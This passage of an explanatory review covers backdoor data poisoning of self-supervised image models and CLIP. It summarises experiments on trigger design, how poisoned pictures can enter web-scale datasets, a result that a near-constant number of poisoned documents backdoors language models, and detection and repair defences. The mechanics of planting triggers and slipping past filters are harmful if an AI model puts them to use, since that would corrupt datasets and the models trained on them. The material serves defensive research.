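They report how many pictures of other classes the model assigned to the target class. Dividing their averages over ten targets by the 4,950 pictures of other classes gives these rates:

| Training method | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 (matches two crops) | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| BYOL (matches two crops) | 0.3% | 29.1% |
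| MSF (also matches similar pictures) | 0.3% | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw (puts pieces of a picture in order) | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| RotNet (predicts how a picture was rotated) | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Attack success rates varied widely around the averages. With BYOL, the rate was 6% when the target was "vacuum cleaner" and 74% when it was "gas mask". Jigsaw and RotNet resisted the attack, but they are older methods whose clean accuracy was only about 20%, compared with 50% to 62% for the others.

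Saha and colleagues suggest that the square makes two crops easy to match, because it looks almost the same in both while the dog may look different. The model learns to detect the square, and because the square appears only with Rottweilers, the model represents the square and Rottweilers similarly.

To test this, they made the square appear in only one of the two crops, and the number of misclassified pictures fell from 461 to 52. If only one crop of a Rottweiler contains the square, only the dog can help the model match the two. To work, a trigger therefore has to survive both crops. The CIFAR-10 corner mark in the earlier calculation had a 31% chance of surviving one crop whole, so its chance of surviving two would be about 10%.

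Spreading the square over many classes also weakened its effect. When Saha and colleagues put it on 6,500 random pictures, ten times as many as before, accuracy on marked test pictures was only about 5 points lower than a clean model's. They attribute the small effect to the square not being linked to any particular class.

A user with some clean pictures can repair such a model by training a new one to reproduce the similarities the old model computes between them. Saha and colleagues did this with a quarter of the original pictures, all clean and unlabelled. In models with twice as much poison as before, the number of misclassified pictures fell from 1,683 to 38, but accuracy on clean pictures dropped from 50.1% to 44.6%. With only 5% of the pictures, accuracy dropped to 32.1%.

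### The attacks re-tested in 2026

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, tested six attacks of this kind under the same conditions to see whether a dataset's owner could use such a backdoor to prove that somebody had trained on it. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, chose "truck" as the target class and trained with four methods that match two crops. They then repeated the test on 100 ImageNet classes with the four attacks that had worked at least sometimes.

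| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured square, as in Saha and colleagues | 13% to 39% | Near chance |
| CTRL, a faint pattern in the colours | 10% to 98% | Near chance |
| BLTO, a trigger generated by a network | 91% to 93% | About 10 points lower |
| Noisy Alignment, a trigger beside a picture of the target class | Over 88% | About 85% to nearly 100% |
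| PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder | About 10%, or chance | Not tested |

The simple square did worse on ImageNet than in the original study. Dai and colleagues conclude that this trigger is sensitive to the dataset, and the original results also varied widely between target classes. A weak result for one trigger and target is therefore limited evidence about other triggers and targets.

The most reliable attack, Noisy Alignment, exploits random cropping. The attacker places a picture of the target class next to an unrelated picture that contains the trigger. This layout makes it likely that one crop contains only the target class and the other contains only the unrelated picture and its trigger. Training then pulls the representations of the two crops together.

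The choice of crops may explain why a trigger in only one crop works in Noisy Alignment but hardly worked in the Rottweiler test. Both crops in that test showed the same dog, so the model could match them without the square. In Noisy Alignment the crops have no object in common, so the model has to link the trigger, or something else in the unrelated picture, to the target class. The trigger is the more consistent cue because it stays the same across poisoned images while the unrelated picture changes.

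PoisonedEncoder also joins two whole pictures, while CorruptEncoder pastes an object of the target class and a trigger onto a background picture. Dai and colleagues explain that both attacks assume the training data otherwise contains no images of the target class. CIFAR-10 contains thousands of ordinary truck images, which interfere with the link the attacker wants the model to learn.

### How poisoned pictures could enter a dataset

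An attacker can post pictures and hope that somebody collects them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to make collection much more certain. The paper examined ten popular datasets and found that many do not exist as one fixed set of files, partly because of cost, privacy and copyright.

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. The content at an address may change after the dataset's builder has checked it, so whoever controls the address later also controls the training example. Other datasets are snapshots of websites that the public can edit. A false edit can end up in the snapshot even if moderators soon remove it from the site.

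A dataset builder can publish a digital fingerprint of each file, so that a user's software can reject a file that has changed. The fingerprint does not help if the picture was already poisoned when the builder recorded it, and it causes the software to reject pictures that a website has harmlessly resized. When copying an editable site, the builder can copy the pages in random order or wait long enough for moderators to undo false edits. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

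### Does the number or the share of poisoned pictures matter?

A larger dataset makes an attack harder if the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of images is enough.

Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 images in datasets ranging from 50,000 to three million images. The backdoor's strength hardly changed, although the share of poisoned images fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With only 75 poisoned images, the backdoor stayed strong in datasets of up to one million images but weakened at two and three million. So above some minimum, the number of poisoned images mattered much more than their share, but that minimum seemed to rise with the size of the dataset.

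The clearest evidence for a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from text models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Both attacks used triggers the attackers had invented, so few if any clean examples contradicted the false link, however large the dataset was. This may explain both results. A larger web dataset would contain more clean images with a common watermark, which might protect against that kind of trigger, but these experiments did not test this.

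Other image results fit less well with the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned images, whatever the size of the dataset. In the attack on a single image, three poisoned copies in a dataset of three million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 copies in a dataset of 15 million succeeded only 20% of the time. Each test used 32 models, so chance could explain the difference, but using five times as many copies did not make the attack more successful.

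Saha and colleagues marked every picture of one class, about 1,300, in both the 100-class dataset and the full ImageNet. The attack success rate averaged 34% over ten targets in the smaller dataset, but was only about 2% in the full one, where they tested a single target, "Rottweiler". The full dataset has ten times as many classes, including several similar dog breeds, and the model classified many marked pictures as those breeds instead. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

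### Finding poisoned pictures by their neighbours

Earlier methods for finding poisoned images compare images with the same label, but web data has no labels. Poisoned images are also so rare in web data that they barely affect any average. Huang and colleagues found that they can be detected because they are so rare.

A backdoored CLIP model gives all pictures with the same trigger similar representations, far from those of ordinary pictures. The defender compares each picture with a random batch of about 2,000 others, because in the whole dataset the poisoned pictures would be one another's neighbours. If one picture in 10,000 is poisoned, a poisoned picture is usually the only one in its batch, so its nearest neighbours are distant clean pictures. An ordinary picture of a dog, by contrast, has other dogs, or at least other animals, nearby.

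The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 16 in most of the tests. A better one compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

score(q) = (1/k) Σₒ dₖ(q) / dₖ(o)

Here q is the picture being examined, o runs over its k nearest neighbours, and dₖ is the distance from a point to its own k-th neighbour. Suppose k = 2, and dₖ is 6 for the picture, 2 for one neighbour and 3 for the other. The score is then (6/2 + 6/3)/2 = 2.5. A picture scores about 1 if the data around it is as dense as the data around its neighbours. A variant called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many directions the data around that neighbour spreads in. With a power of 2 for both neighbours, the same picture would score (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5.

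Huang and colleagues could obtain only 2.3 million of the pictures in Conceptual Captions because many links no longer worked. They poisoned this dataset in different ways, trained a CLIP model on it and scored every picture with DAO. Then they removed the 10% of pictures with the highest scores and trained a new model. The false-alarm column gives the share of clean pictures that a defender would have to flag to find 95% of the poisoned ones.

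| Trigger | Share poisoned | Attack success before | False alarms | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 0.01% | 100% | 0.28% | 0% |
| Patch, true captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 11.45% | 0% |
| Faint Hello Kitty picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| Faint wave pattern | 0.1% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Photo filter over the whole picture | 0.1% | 78.7% | 0.27% | 9.6% |
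| Three triggers with different targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 4.30% | 15.0% |

Clean accuracy changed by at most about one point. It was already low, at around 17% on ImageNet, because the model had trained on little data by CLIP's standards.

A false-alarm rate of 0.28% is very good for cleaning a dataset but too high for accusing anyone of poisoning it. In a set of 2.3 million pictures, it means wrongly flagging about 6,400 clean pictures for some 220 poisoned ones. Poisoned pictures with true captions were the hardest to find. Removing 10% of the dataset probably left at least 80 of the 1,600 poisoned pictures behind, which were too few to plant the backdoor again.

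Scoring took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, whereas two methods developed for labelled data took 4.1 and 11.2 hours. These times exclude training the CLIP model whose representations the defender needs. That training took about 100 processor-hours, or roughly a day on the same four processors.

The score worked less well with a vision transformer, and it barely helped to find patched pictures with true captions. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers clean the data with a convolutional network and then train any model they like on the remaining pictures.

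The method also fails if poisoned pictures are common and k is too small. With 10% of the data poisoned, a batch of 2,048 contains about 205 poisoned pictures, so with k = 16, all of a poisoned picture's nearest neighbours may be poisoned too. The DAO score then ranked a poisoned picture above a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With k = 256, which exceeds the number of poisoned pictures in the batch, the figure rose to nearly 100%. However, an attacker would struggle to poison a tenth of a web dataset.

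### A birthday cake and missing pictures

Huang and colleagues also scored the original Conceptual Captions pictures, which they had not poisoned, and looked at those with the highest scores. These included similar pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The picture and caption appeared 798 times, in about 0.03% of the dataset. That is more than twice as many as the poisoned pictures Carlini and Terzis used in their attack.

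To find out whether this repetition had created a natural backdoor, the researchers used a form of trigger inversion, searching for a mask and a pattern that would make any picture similar to the cake caption. The resulting trigger succeeded on 92.38% of ImageNet test pictures with their own model and on 98.92% with a public model from the OpenCLIP project.

As a control, they searched twice for a trigger for "great white shark", and the triggers they found worked only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. However, the search for the cake trigger started from one of the cake pictures, while the control searches started from random values. Since a picture of a cake does show a cake, even a model without a backdoor might respond to a large piece of the picture. The comparison would have been fairer if the control searches had started from a picture of a shark. The most direct test would be to train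 another model without the 798 pictures.

The 798 copies were counted in the smaller collection, but the released model was trained on a larger one, Conceptual 12M. The result on the released model therefore suggests that it learned from similar repeated pictures, but does not show which files caused the backdoor.

Other high-scoring pictures contained only a notice that the image was no longer available. These notices are a side effect of distributing a dataset as a list of web addresses. When a website removes a picture, it may return a notice instead, but the dataset keeps the old caption. The model then has to match the same grey notice with captions about weddings, cars and football.

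Such a notice can appear very often without becoming a strong trigger for any one class, because the captions paired with it have little in common. Training on it is still wasteful, and Huang and colleagues think noisy pictures like these explain why removing 10% of the data did so little harm.

### Removing pictures with watermarks

A dataset builder could also train a detector for visible watermarks and leave out every picture that contains one. This would remove accidental shortcuts, such as the Chinese text on the pictures of cartons, along with any poisoned pictures whose trigger looks like an ordinary watermark. The density score cannot replace such a detector because it measures how isolated a picture's representation is, and a watermarked picture of a carton may still lie close to other pictures of cartons.

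But an imperfect filter can make a watermark a stronger predictor of the target label. In the earlier example, 13,000 ordinary pictures and 300 poisoned ones had an agency's watermark, and 2.4% of them had the target label. Suppose a filter removes 95% of the ordinary ones, but the attacker has made the watermark slightly fainter so that all 300 poisoned pictures pass. Then 32% of the remaining 950 pictures have the target label, because the filter has removed most of the ordinary pictures that would have kept the model from associating the watermark with that label.

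Carlini and Terzis also note that the software that removes duplicate pictures from web datasets is designed to improve the data, not to stop attackers. An attacker can get past it by adding a little noise to each copy. A watermark filter designed to improve picture quality would have the same limitation.

### Watermark-like triggers against cleaning methods

Retraining CLIP from scratch is expensive, so a user who suspects a backdoor may prefer to repair the trained model. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, tested whether existing repair methods remove backdoors whose triggers resemble ordinary marks. To plant the backdoors, they further trained OpenAI's CLIP models on 400,000 clean pairs and 2,000 poisoned ones, with "banana" as the target. This is much cheaper than poisoning the original training data, but it assumes the attacker controls about 0.5% of the pairs used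 in this further training.

Earlier tests had mostly used patches or overlays of random noise. Singh and colleagues added four patterns with more structure:

- a patch of coloured stripes, each one pixel wide
- the same kind of stripes over the whole picture at 3% opacity
- pale triangles over the whole picture at 15% opacity
- the word "Watermarked" in red at 50% opacity

They tested two existing methods, CleanCLIP and RoCLIP. CleanCLIP trains the model further on clean picture-caption pairs, and also teaches it to match each picture with a heavily altered copy and each caption with an altered copy. This is meant to make each encoder learn from its own kind of data, which should weaken false links between pictures and captions. RoCLIP combines altered pictures with captions from a changing pool. Its inventors designed it for training from scratch, so it may be at a disadvantage when used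 to repair a finished model.

For a model with a convolutional image encoder, the attack success rates on ImageNet were:

| Trigger | No repair | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | Perturb and recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 75.1% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 82.0% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise overlay | 99.4% | 1.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Striped overlay | 95.6% | 7.0% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
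| Triangles | 85.7% | 37.1% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| "Watermarked" | 95.6% | 59.1% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

Clean accuracy fell from about 57% to 53% with CleanCLIP and with perturb and recover, and to between 47% and 48% with RoCLIP.

Singh and colleagues suspect that CleanCLIP works better against noise triggers because its alterations disturb pictures in a similar way but leave stripes and letters intact. When they added stripes to the alterations, CleanCLIP removed the striped overlay but still failed on the word "Watermarked". So this kind of repair works best when the user can guess what the trigger looks like. Heavy alterations can also make a caption false. For example, flipping a picture captioned "a dog to the left of a cat" puts the dog on the right.

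Their own method, perturb and recover, doesn't depend on a guess about the trigger. It trains the model on clean pairs with the usual CLIP loss, while pushing its representations away from those of the poisoned model. For pictures, the distance from the old model is

S = average of ‖φ(x) − φₚ(x)‖²

where φ(x) is the current representation of picture x and φₚ(x) is the poisoned model's. The method calculates the same distance for captions, subtracts the average of the two from the loss, and stops pushing on either one when it exceeds 2.15. Since all representations have length 1, S equals 2 minus twice the average similarity. A value of 2.15 means an average similarity of about −0.08, so by then the new representation of a picture has almost nothing in common with the old one.

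The usual loss keeps each picture close to its caption. This loss depends only on the similarities between pictures and captions, so in principle the model could rotate all of its representations in the same way and keep the backdoor. In the experiments, the backdoor usually weakens, but the method does not guarantee this.

The repair worked less well on a vision transformer. The striped patch still worked 50.1% of the time after the repair and the word "Watermarked" 37.3%, compared with 86.8% and 62.9% after CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues also tested how often a marked picture retrieved the target caption among its five best matches, and for the triangles this rate was still 91.5% after their repair. A low attack success rate in classification therefore does not show that the model is safe for searching pictures and captions.

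All of these repairs used 250,000 clean pairs, and a user who can't trust web data may not have that many. Singh and colleagues also repaired the transformer with the same number of artificial pictures and captions. The success rate of the striped patch fell to 15.9% and that of the word "Watermarked" to 5.9%, both lower than with real pictures. The repair also reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet from nearly 60% to about 50%.
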